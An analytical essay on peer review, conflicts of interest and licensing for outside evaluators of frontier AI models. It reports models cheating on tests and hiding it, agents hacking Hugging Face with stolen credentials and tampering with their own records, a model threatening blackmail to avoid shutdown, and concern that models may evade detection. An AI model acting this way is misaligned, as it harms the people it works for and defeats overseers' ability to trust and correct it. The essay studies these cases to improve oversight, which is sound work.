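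The right choice also depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. A business that wants finished software should count cheating as failure, because it can't use a program that passes the tests without working. Someone who wants to know what the model could do at its best has more reason to worry that METR's standard method underestimates it.

To judge METR's choice, a reviewer would need more than a summary score and a confidence interval. The reviewer would need the attempts that METR marked as cheating, and a sample of the unmarked ones in case METR missed some cheating. The reviewer would also need the exact instructions, because METR believes that their wording and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and the results for each task, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The best evidence would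 be a new run with the loopholes closed, which would show whether the model could do the tasks without cheating.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the developer under assessment. The conclusion may well be right, but a reviewer could not confirm it from METR's own test data alone.

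METR also found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or hid what it had done. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A reviewer might object that this makes a real improvement hard to recognise. METR answers that distinguishing a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

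OpenAI had the right to approve the post, and had also reviewed METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said both sides understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

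### How METR corrected its calculations

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the formula behind its time horizons. The software that fitted curves of success rate against task length penalised steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularisation, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, which succeed at most of the available tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty's effect cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

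In its note on the fix, METR did not say who had noticed the mistake. Outsiders could have found it, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data. At least one person, Gus Hamilton, used this access to try a different formula, a curve from survival analysis (the statistics of how long people or machines last before they die or fail). METR then included this type of curve in its own comparison.

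METR's note covers more than the original mistake. It tests about a dozen ways of fitting the curve and finds that reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One test changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the model's estimated success on hard ones.

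A model could get a longer horizon by failing at easy tasks, which few lay readers would suspect but a statistician could discover from the public data in an afternoon or so. Other weaknesses are harder to fix from outside. METR's suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only five of those 31 and had estimated the rest. According to a calculation in the March note, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that METR lists as 16 hours might easily be a 6-hour task. Re-analysis can show how much this uncertainty matters, but improving the estimates requires paying people to do the tasks.

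About 85% of the tasks are also private, to keep developers from training on them. When METR left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. This could mean that the model had seen the public tasks before. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks behind most of the difference. METR concluded that Opus 4.6 was probably just good at that kind of task, and that the drop showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. This explanation is plausible, but a reviewer would have to take Anthropic's word for part of it.

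The estimates stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide, under all of these changes. But the changes do suggest that the estimates are not precise enough to quote a horizon to the nearest hour.

### The dispute over scheming evaluations

Peers can also criticise a whole line of research. In July 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute examined scheming evaluations, which put a model in a test scenario to see whether it secretly acts against its users' or developers' wishes. They argued that many such studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses or control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the AISI researchers compared these studies to 1970s research on sign language in apes, in which excited researchers had read too much into a few striking examples.

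In one study, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage included little about how the researchers had arrived at this result. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that when a model found a harmless alternative, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying that he was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one looked best to the model.

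Lynch argues in defence that the model could still have accepted being replaced. He also thought it important to show people what the risk looks like, and a deliberately shocking demonstration does that well. Both points are reasonable if the claim is that a model *can* blackmail someone under pressure. They don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. A control condition would help, such as running the same scenario without the shutdown plan. If the model threatened the user just as often, a wish to avoid being shut down could not be the explanation.

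Researchers in the criticized field replied that the institute's objections did not apply to everyone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt that people were grouping his work with weaker studies, although the institute had credited his 2024 paper with a "strong control condition". Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, said that the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest, as the institute itself had said. He agreed that machine learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but argued that AI changes so fast that the field also needs quicker, less rigorous exploration.

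The critique led to a public argument about standards, in which the critics and their targets agreed on quite a lot. The institute's researchers have also begun to state their hypotheses before designing their own experiments. As far as Transformer's account shows, the critique did not lead to a retraction.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the critique showed that evaluations used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". The institute, though, had called for better methods because it took the risk seriously. Evaluators who criticise one another in public therefore have to accept that people who oppose all testing may quote them. They might be tempted to keep their doubts private, which would leave everyone else with a worse idea of how reliable the tests are.

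### Broken questions in widely used tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare models. Faulty questions affect the results of every evaluator that uses the benchmark. In 2026, two popular benchmarks turned out to have many more faulty questions than their users had assumed.

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, or 42% of the original set in total. In Tier 4, the hardest part, the changes affected 19 of the 50 problems.

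The corrected FrontierMath scores were higher for all the models, but the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). People who had used the original scores to compare models were therefore not badly misled, but anyone who had used them to judge models' mathematical ability had underestimated it. Underestimating ability is the more dangerous mistake if a safety decision depends on the score.

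Epoch found the errors in its own benchmark. Outsiders would have had trouble finding them first because only twelve of the 338 remaining problems are public, although OpenAI has access to more. Keeping the rest secret stops models from learning the answers, but it also prevents other mathematicians from noticing wrong ones.

The second case involved SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) presented it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder and more realistic successor to earlier tests. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace an older benchmark that OpenAI had helped create and now considered unreliable. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later.

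By then, OpenAI had examined the 731 public tasks, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming a view before looking at the AI's analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

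Some tests rejected working programs because they required details that the instructions had not mentioned. Others were so lax that an incomplete program could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

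OpenAI had some interest in the result when it corrected SWE-bench Pro, an outside organisation's test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's programming tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on it in one comparison, against 64 to 84 on other tests. But the analytics firm Artificial Analysis lost confidence in the benchmark before OpenAI did, and dropped it in mid-June after finding that some models copied the correct solution from a project's history.

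A peer would also question OpenAI's audit because the engineers looked only at the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. If the filter missed many broken tasks among the other 445, the true share of broken tasks is higher than 30%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Lax tests and copied solutions could each explain part of this. Because the 731 tasks are public, Scale AI or anyone else can check OpenAI's judgements task by task, which outsiders can't do for most of FrontierMath.

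### Rechecking the Hugging Face investigation

An incident investigation is harder to check than a benchmark because the event happened once and most of the evidence belongs to the company involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were unusually open about the weaknesses of their report on the attack by OpenAI's agents, so readers can work out fairly precisely what another expert could verify.

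Six days on site was short by METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. The extra visits changed the report considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a project, as they had thought.

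They also tested whether the new data was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where the attack developed. The check is sensible, and an outside expert can follow the reasoning, but only someone with the transcripts could repeat it.

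Relying on AI for the analysis is a more serious limitation. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of the model lying or presenting events misleadingly, but they could not rule it out.

The investigators did notice ordinary errors in the agents' work. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they did not realise this for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' reports were often "wrong, overconfident, or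 really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

The investigators could not have read so much material themselves in six days. Without AI, they would probably have written a much narrower report. A second reviewer could reduce the risk of relying on AI by having a different company's model read the same transcripts, since two unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistakes or protect the same agents. OpenAI would have to allow this, and it might not want a competitor's model to process the transcripts.

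Outsiders can check some of the findings more easily than others. Hugging Face's own account supports the finding about when the attack on its systems ended. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. That estimate supports the investigators' explanation of why so many agents tried to cheat, and other experts can examine the test for themselves.

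Outsiders cannot check the agents' reasoning in the same way. The private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim extracts from this reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed the method and exact counts behind a chart of when the agents' computing environments had reset, so outsiders can see the chart's shape but cannot test it.

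The report states that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own records. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. Another expert might reasonably prefer either definition, but would have to read a sample of transcripts to judge which better describes the agents' behaviour.

Nobody can properly replicate the incident, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators were never able to question the model. OpenAI's own published report is only a partial cross-check, since it drew on the investigators' work.

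### Checks inside evaluators

Evaluators can catch some mistakes before outsiders see their work. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had to reconstruct the times of the agents' actions, so they tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. They also spot-checked the AI's analysis by hand where they could. METR's March note is a more thorough example, because its author looked for further faults after METR had fixed the known one.

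These checks came from people at METR or working with it, who know the material best but may share the same assumptions. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face draft came from outside this group, but OpenAI was the company under investigation. Its comments were useful for correcting facts but could not replace those of an expert with nothing at stake.

The disclosures that Apollo and Transluce have promised help readers judge the circumstances of the work. Readers would also want to know whether anyone who had not worked on the assessment checked its data and reasoning before publication. METR, Apollo and Transluce could each include a short note in their reports with the reviewers' names, whether they worked for the evaluator, and what they had seen. This would take almost no effort and reveal no trade secrets. It would also give the reviewers a reason to be careful, because their reputations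 would suffer if they had missed something obvious.

### Why secrecy and release dates get in the way

In most sciences, an editor sends a paper to experts in other institutions, who may take months to reply. An evaluator of an unreleased model can rarely arrange this kind of review. Its confidentiality agreement usually covers the evidence a reviewer would most want, such as the model's raw reasoning or the developer's internal test results. Each reviewer would need the developer's permission, so the developer could influence the choice of reviewers as well as the choice of evaluator.

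A reviewer who waits until the model is on sale avoids some of these problems but may be testing a different system from the one the evaluator tested. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its final form and in a version without the usual safeguards, and customers cannot normally get the second version. If the developer later updates or withdraws the model, even the public version may no longer be available.

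Time is just as short. SecureBio had four working days to test Astra, and a reviewer could easily have spent that long reading the transcripts. Developers want the results before they release a model, and every week of delay costs them money and may help a competitor. Slow review also leaves the public with outdated results. METR's time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, so a result that spent nine months in review would describe a model already far behind the best.

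A developer could still allow a few days for an outside expert to examine the decisions most likely to change the conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would have meant examining some of the attempts METR had marked as cheating and the benchmark scores from OpenAI that METR relied on. A fuller re-analysis could follow. It would come too late to affect the release, but it could change how much weight people give to the same evaluator's report on the next model.

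## The shortage of qualified peers without ties to developers

A developer that allowed a few days for outside review would still have to find a reviewer. That person needs to know frontier models well enough to catch a specialist's mistakes, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. Few people meet both requirements, because many of those with the knowledge gained it at a developer or an evaluator.

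### How many people could do the work

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could competently review a frontier evaluation. The nearest estimate covers a much broader group. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the technical AI safety field had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and that non-technical AI safety work had about 500.

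The count of 600 probably includes many researchers who have never run or checked an evaluation, and it probably leaves out biologists and security specialists who could judge a test in their own field but don't think of themselves as AI safety researchers. The count is also rough, since the estimates for earlier years went up when the author changed the model behind it.

Evaluators' staff numbers are smaller but more certain. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 in October 2026. Its website lists 25 technical staff, besides its leadership. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, CNBC reports. These people have different expertise, so someone who can design a hacking test may not be able to check one on biological weapons.

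METR's own assignments already occupy much of its staff. In its first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). By October, six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). If all six are technical, they make up about a quarter of the technical staff listed on METR's website, and METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments. It is unlikely to have many people left to check Apollo's or Transluce's work.

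More money has not solved the problem. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, wrote in an undated online post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR's recruiting depended partly on fundraising because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. She later told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised substantial funds. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays the interview, mentions advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR's unfilled vacancies are evidence that qualified researchers are scarce, but they don't show how scarce, since METR may simply be very selective.

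It is even less clear where the qualified people work. Leading developers employ thousands of people, but only some of them do work similar to evaluation. Brundage and colleagues write, without giving a percentage, that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier companies, and that excluding all of these experts from audits could leave too few qualified auditors.

### Which ties matter

A peer who reviews an evaluation needs some independence from the evaluator as well as the developer. The people who best understand METR's methods include its former employees and the staff of other evaluators, who often know one another. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, for example, helped found the same forum. METR's website lists Ryan Greenblatt, who is also known for his work at Redwood Research, among its technical staff. Redwood was METR's partner in the summer review of OpenAI. A Redwood researcher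 asked to review METR's work might therefore have to assess the work of a friend.

Current employment is the easiest tie to detect. Employees risk their careers if they criticise an evaluation that was favourable to their employer, and outsiders are unlikely to be persuaded if they defend it.

A researcher who left a developer three years ago may still own shares that would lose value if the developer's model failed an evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would ban direct equity only for lead auditors and let other team members disclose their holdings instead. Their rule keeps more experts available, but a junior member with shares might run the test on which the lead's conclusion depends.

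A rule can cover a reviewer's job applications and offers, but not the hope of working for a developer, which leaves no record until the reviewer applies. Formal talks, like those one METR evaluator had with Anthropic during an assessment, are easy to disclose. But developers pay so well that almost any young reviewer might want to work for one eventually.

Evaluators are commonly former colleagues of the people whose work they assess. METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Someone who once worked on a developer's safety team knows where to look for problems, but may judge former colleagues too leniently. Past employment can also produce the opposite bias. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told TIME she had been one of its most openly critical employees.

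Personal relationships are harder to regulate, because staff directories rarely reveal them and most people would rather not disclose them. A reviewer who shares a funder with an evaluator has a reason to go easy on it, since embarrassing the evaluator would also embarrass the funder. A reviewer who relies on a developer for access may soften a review to protect that access, even if the review is unpaid.

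These ties differ in strength, and not all of them should exclude a reviewer. A reviewer who holds shares in a developer gains directly from a favourable verdict, but one who spent a summer at the company eight years ago may have no stake in the result.

### The dispute over METR

METR's independence became a public issue in September 2026, after Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted to embed. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks and other critics pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR said it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

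That addresses company money, but Sacks's complaint was about investors and staff. METR's rules on money have become stricter. Barnes wrote in her earlier post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by such employees or at their direction.

In September a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund organisations that support METR. Protos relayed the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not benefit from them personally. According to Bass, the money passes through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. METR's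 list of supporters includes neither organisation, but the list is incomplete.

Even if Bass were right, METR would only have a donor whose charitable funds grew when Anthropic did well. That would be a reason for disclosure, but a much weaker incentive than if METR owned shares itself.

The criticism about personal ties has a firmer basis, because METR itself disclosed them. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant would generally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the company under audit.

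Gyges is right that METR would struggle to meet that standard. But METR often cannot replace a conflicted evaluator with someone who has similar training, as an accounting firm usually can with an auditor. Someone who rejects METR for its ties has to say who should do the work instead, and whether those people could do it equally well. The ties also do not prove that METR softened a finding, and in March it found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

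In October, Anthropic and METR agreed on publication terms that address some of these worries. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted information. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic planned three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs approval to publish.

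These terms limit what Anthropic can do to a report after METR has written it, but they cannot show whether a friendship influenced the draft. A reviewer from outside METR could look for such influence by reading the evidence and asking whether a less friendly evaluator would have reached the same conclusion, but that reviewer would have to come from the same small field.

### A calculation with invented numbers

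The figures in this example are invented because no reliable ones exist. Suppose that 200 people could competently review a frontier evaluation. If 120 of them work for developers, 30 left a developer recently, and another 20 have ties to the evaluator whose work needs review, only 30 people are without any of these ties.

A broad evaluation might need three reviewers, one each for hacking, biology and the behaviour of AI agents. If the 30 people divide evenly, each speciality has ten. Most have other work, so suppose only one in five is free at a given time. That leaves two people in each speciality, enough for two panels of three.

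The number of panels that can sit at once is the smallest value, across the specialities, of

a × n, rounded down to a whole number

Here n is the number of eligible people in a speciality and a is the share of them who are free. The speciality with the fewest free people therefore limits how many panels can sit. If the 30 people were 15 specialists in hacking, ten in agents and five in biology, only one biologist would be free, so only one panel could sit.

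Now suppose the rules exclude only employees of the developer being assessed, say 30 of the 120 people who work for developers. They still exclude people who recently left a developer and people with ties to the evaluator. This change readmits 90 people, bringing the number eligible to 120. Each speciality then has 40 eligible people, eight of whom are free, so eight panels can sit at once.

The extra capacity comes entirely from rival developers. Three quarters of the eligible people now work for one. If organisers filled each seat at random, and rivals' staff were equally common in every speciality, the chance of a panel with at least two rivals' employees would be

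3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ = 84%

The chance of a panel with no rivals' employees would be 0.25³, or less than 2%. Organisers could limit the number of these employees on each panel, but that would reduce their capacity.

| Rule for each three-person panel | Panels that can sit at once |
|---|---|
| No employee of any developer | 2 |
| At most one employee of a rival | 3 |
| At most two employees of rivals | 6 |
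| Any number of rivals' employees | 8 |

If each three-person panel can include at most one employee of a rival developer, the six available people without ties can fill only three panels, because each panel needs two of them. Allowing two such employees per panel makes six panels possible, but it puts a heavy burden on the one member without ties, who may have to argue with two colleagues from the industry.

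All eight panels would be independent of the company assessed, but most would not be independent of the industry. Some developers' interests conflict, since a company may be pleased if a competitor's model looks dangerous, and these might cancel out on a panel. Interests that developers share, such as avoiding expensive new tests, would not cancel out.

### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

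Disclosure keeps everyone eligible and lets readers decide how much to trust the review. It also means reviewers give up some privacy, particularly when the tie is a relationship. METR's note about social ties gives no names, so readers cannot tell how involved the people with those ties were in the assessment. An outside body could receive the names in confidence and confirm that none of the ties was too close, so that employees would not have to list their friends publicly.

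Apollo Research charges fees for its evaluations, but according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. It also refuses payment that depends on the outcome. The published recusal rule does not mention friendships or job discussions. A wider rule would catch more bias, but a small evaluator might have to exclude the only person who knows a particular kind of test.

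American drug regulation offers some evidence on what excluding experts with financial ties achieves. The Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, and many of those experts have ties to drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members withdrew.

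The researchers then recalculated the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. In most meetings the margin became less favourable to the drug under review, but excluding those members would not have reversed any recommendation.

This is mildly reassuring for anyone who has to use conflicted experts, but removing a person's vote from the count does not remove what they said before the vote, which may have persuaded others. The recalculation also does not show how replacements would have voted. In addition, a review of an AI evaluation rarely ends in a simple yes or no. If a conflicted reviewer persuades a panel to call a risk "moderate" instead of "serious", the change could matter a great deal without reversing any majority.

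Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied committee members' votes from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug. Those with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no clear bias in its favour. The association was strongest among members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.

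If AI evaluation works similarly, a reviewer who consults only for OpenAI should worry readers more than one who has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Organisers could then exclude reviewers whose only tie is to the developer being assessed and ask the rest to disclose their ties. However, reviewers with ties to several companies may still favour the industry as a whole, which is hard to detect from votes on individual drugs.

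A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and an evaluator or reviewing body. The wait weakens old loyalties and makes pleasing a future employer less tempting. If the 30 recent leavers in the example left at an even rate over two years, and the rules exclude them for the full two years, a one-year period would readmit 15 of them. That would raise the number of people without disqualifying ties from 30 to 45 and the number of panels from two to three.

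Researchers' knowledge also becomes outdated during the waiting time. Someone who left a developer two years ago has missed several generations of models. Somebody also has to pay these researchers while they cannot take the job they are best qualified to do. Developers want cooling-off periods for a different reason, to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect intellectual property. If each developer imposes one, an evaluator who has just finished work at Anthropic's offices may be unable to examine OpenAI for months, which further shrinks the pool.

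### Reviewers from rival developers

The nuclear industry has used competitors' staff as reviewers for decades. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams of INPO employees and experienced staff from other plants visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, compare what they see with the industry's standards, and tell managers what to improve. A visiting operator can recognise bad habits that an outsider would miss, and often takes good ideas home.

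Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains that nuclear companies cooperated after Three Mile Island because they expected another serious accident anywhere to damage all of them. Each therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations kept its reports confidential but rated the plants, and chief executives learned the ratings in front of their peers. Embarrassment was a serious penalty because the executives all knew one another.

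Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a severe assessment, and senior executives left the following year. Peer pressure worked much better once a public authority had stopped the plant from earning money.

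AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete far more directly than the power companies did. Most American utilities in the 1980s sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier, so a visitor from another state could learn how a plant worked without taking any business from it. An Anthropic employee who studied OpenAI's training records would almost certainly learn something useful to Anthropic.

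INPO's visitors also assess the plant, whereas the peers needed here would assess an evaluator, which creates another conflict of interest. If a Google employee reviews METR's work on an OpenAI model, METR may be testing a Google model a few months later. The reviewer might be lenient with METR in the hope that METR will be lenient with Google, or attack its methods to discredit a future critic. METR might also hesitate to reject bad advice from a company whose models it needs to access.

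Rival developers' staff would be most useful for narrow technical questions that need little confidential material. They could check whether a scoring rule makes sense, or whether the instructions gave the model a fair chance, and submit written comments that the evaluator publishes with its reply. They should not have the deciding vote on whether the evaluator's conclusion about a competitor is right.

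### Universities and government institutes

Academics usually work for employers that do not sell frontier models, and tenure protects some of them from retaliation. But many need developers' help to do their research. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of programmes through which AI and cloud companies offer researchers free access and computing. None offers long-term access that renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

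African researchers designed Uhura, a test of models in six African languages, and published the results independently. But they tested the models with free credits from OpenAI, one of the developers under assessment, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. SAfriSenti, an academic collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages, relied on university computers and paid cloud services instead. Its researchers had more independence, but volunteers had to label the tweets, which limited the project's size.

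Reviewing someone else's evaluation usually requires less computing power than running one. A university statistician could check METR's curve-fitting without free credits from a developer. Academics are therefore better suited to reviewing statistics and experimental design than to reviews that require recent experience with unreleased models. They also have teaching to do, and a confidential review does little for their careers because they cannot publish it.

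Government institutes have public funding, and some have their own technical staff. However, an institute that takes part in an international test may not be able to run one. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues recorded what ten institutes did in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Institutes | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises in which the institute is known to have run models |
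|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| United States, Japan, France, Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | None |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models and built its analysis tools. National wealth does not fully explain which institutes took on these roles, since Canada is rich and had much the same role as Kenya. The records do not show whether Canada chose that role. They are also incomplete, because the report on the first exercise identifies only its three leaders, and the records may omit other institutes that ran models.

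Staff at an institute that has never run the models may still be useful reviewers. Staff at Canada's institute translated material and wrote the analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse records of cybersecurity tests. This work is close to what a peer does when re-analysing data. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. A Kiswahili speaker who had never run a frontier model could catch mistakes that the institute running it would miss.

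Government employees can also have ties to the evaluators they would review. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and partners, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. If either body reviewed METR's work, it would be judging an organisation that it pays. It would want the work to be good, but it would also have a reason to avoid finding that it had chosen badly. The institutes of Australia or Singapore might be better placed to review METR, although their staff would still need the developer's permission to see confidential evidence.

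### Named reviewers and new recruits

Publishing reviewers' names puts their reputations at stake. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes the case for this in a different field, the evaluation of AI answers about politics and breaking news. The company uses only experts with public reputations and argues that their prominence makes them harder to pressure quietly. Forum AI has a commercial interest in this argument, which promotes its own expert panel, but the incentive it describes is real.

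Naming reviewers publicly works less well when the evidence is secret, because a reviewer who misses a mistake in a confidential file may never be criticised for it. It could also discourage younger researchers from criticising a powerful evaluator where they hope to work. Organisers could publish the names of the panel without saying who made each criticism. That would protect junior members somewhat, although on a panel of three their colleagues would probably guess who had said what.

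Requiring reviewers to be well known would shrink the pool further. The best person to check whether a model had enough attempts at a hacking task may be a young, little-known engineer. A panel could pair that engineer with a better-known chair who has less technical knowledge but whose reputation would suffer more from a careless report.

Training more people is the only remedy that enlarges the field without adding conflicts of interest, but it is slow. The estimated number of technical AI safety workers doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the hypothetical pool of 200 doubled in three years and the proportions stayed the same, it would contain 60 people without disqualifying ties, enough for four panels instead of two. The number of evaluations needing review might grow faster than the pool. Illinois alone will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according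 to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

The share of qualified reviewers without ties to developers may also shrink. New reviewers need practice on real evaluations, which they can get only at developers, evaluators and a few government institutes. Once trained, they can earn much more at a developer. A programme that paid for training but not for permanent posts could end up supplying developers with staff. To keep people, reviewing bodies would need to offer a career with competitive pay and enough time for research between reviews.

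## Licensing, inspection and penalties by public authorities

Peers can tell an evaluator that its work is poor, but they cannot make it open its files or stop it from taking more work. A public authority can do both if the law gives it the power. The authority would have to recruit from the same small field of experts, but it could pay its staff from public money and forbid them to own shares in developers.

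The authority first decides which evaluators to admit. Under a registration scheme, an evaluator supplies its name and an outline of its methods, and the authority publishes them. Accreditation also requires a higher body to find the evaluator competent. A licensing law also makes it illegal to do the work without permission. Admitted evaluators must follow rules of conduct, such as a ban on fees that depend on the result.

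Inspectors choose a few of an evaluator's finished evaluations, read the files behind them and decide whether the evidence supported each report. Complaints from employees, developers or the public can alert them to problems that a sample would miss. If they find a fault, the authority can order a correction, fine the evaluator, or suspend or revoke its license.

Suppose an evaluator tried each hacking task only once and reported that a model could not break into a company's network. An inspector who read the file would notice the single attempts, which a register would not reveal. The inspector could order a second test and check whether the evaluator had taken the same shortcut elsewhere. Without inspections, the authority would have to wait for a complaint, and few people outside the evaluator and the developer would know enough to make one.

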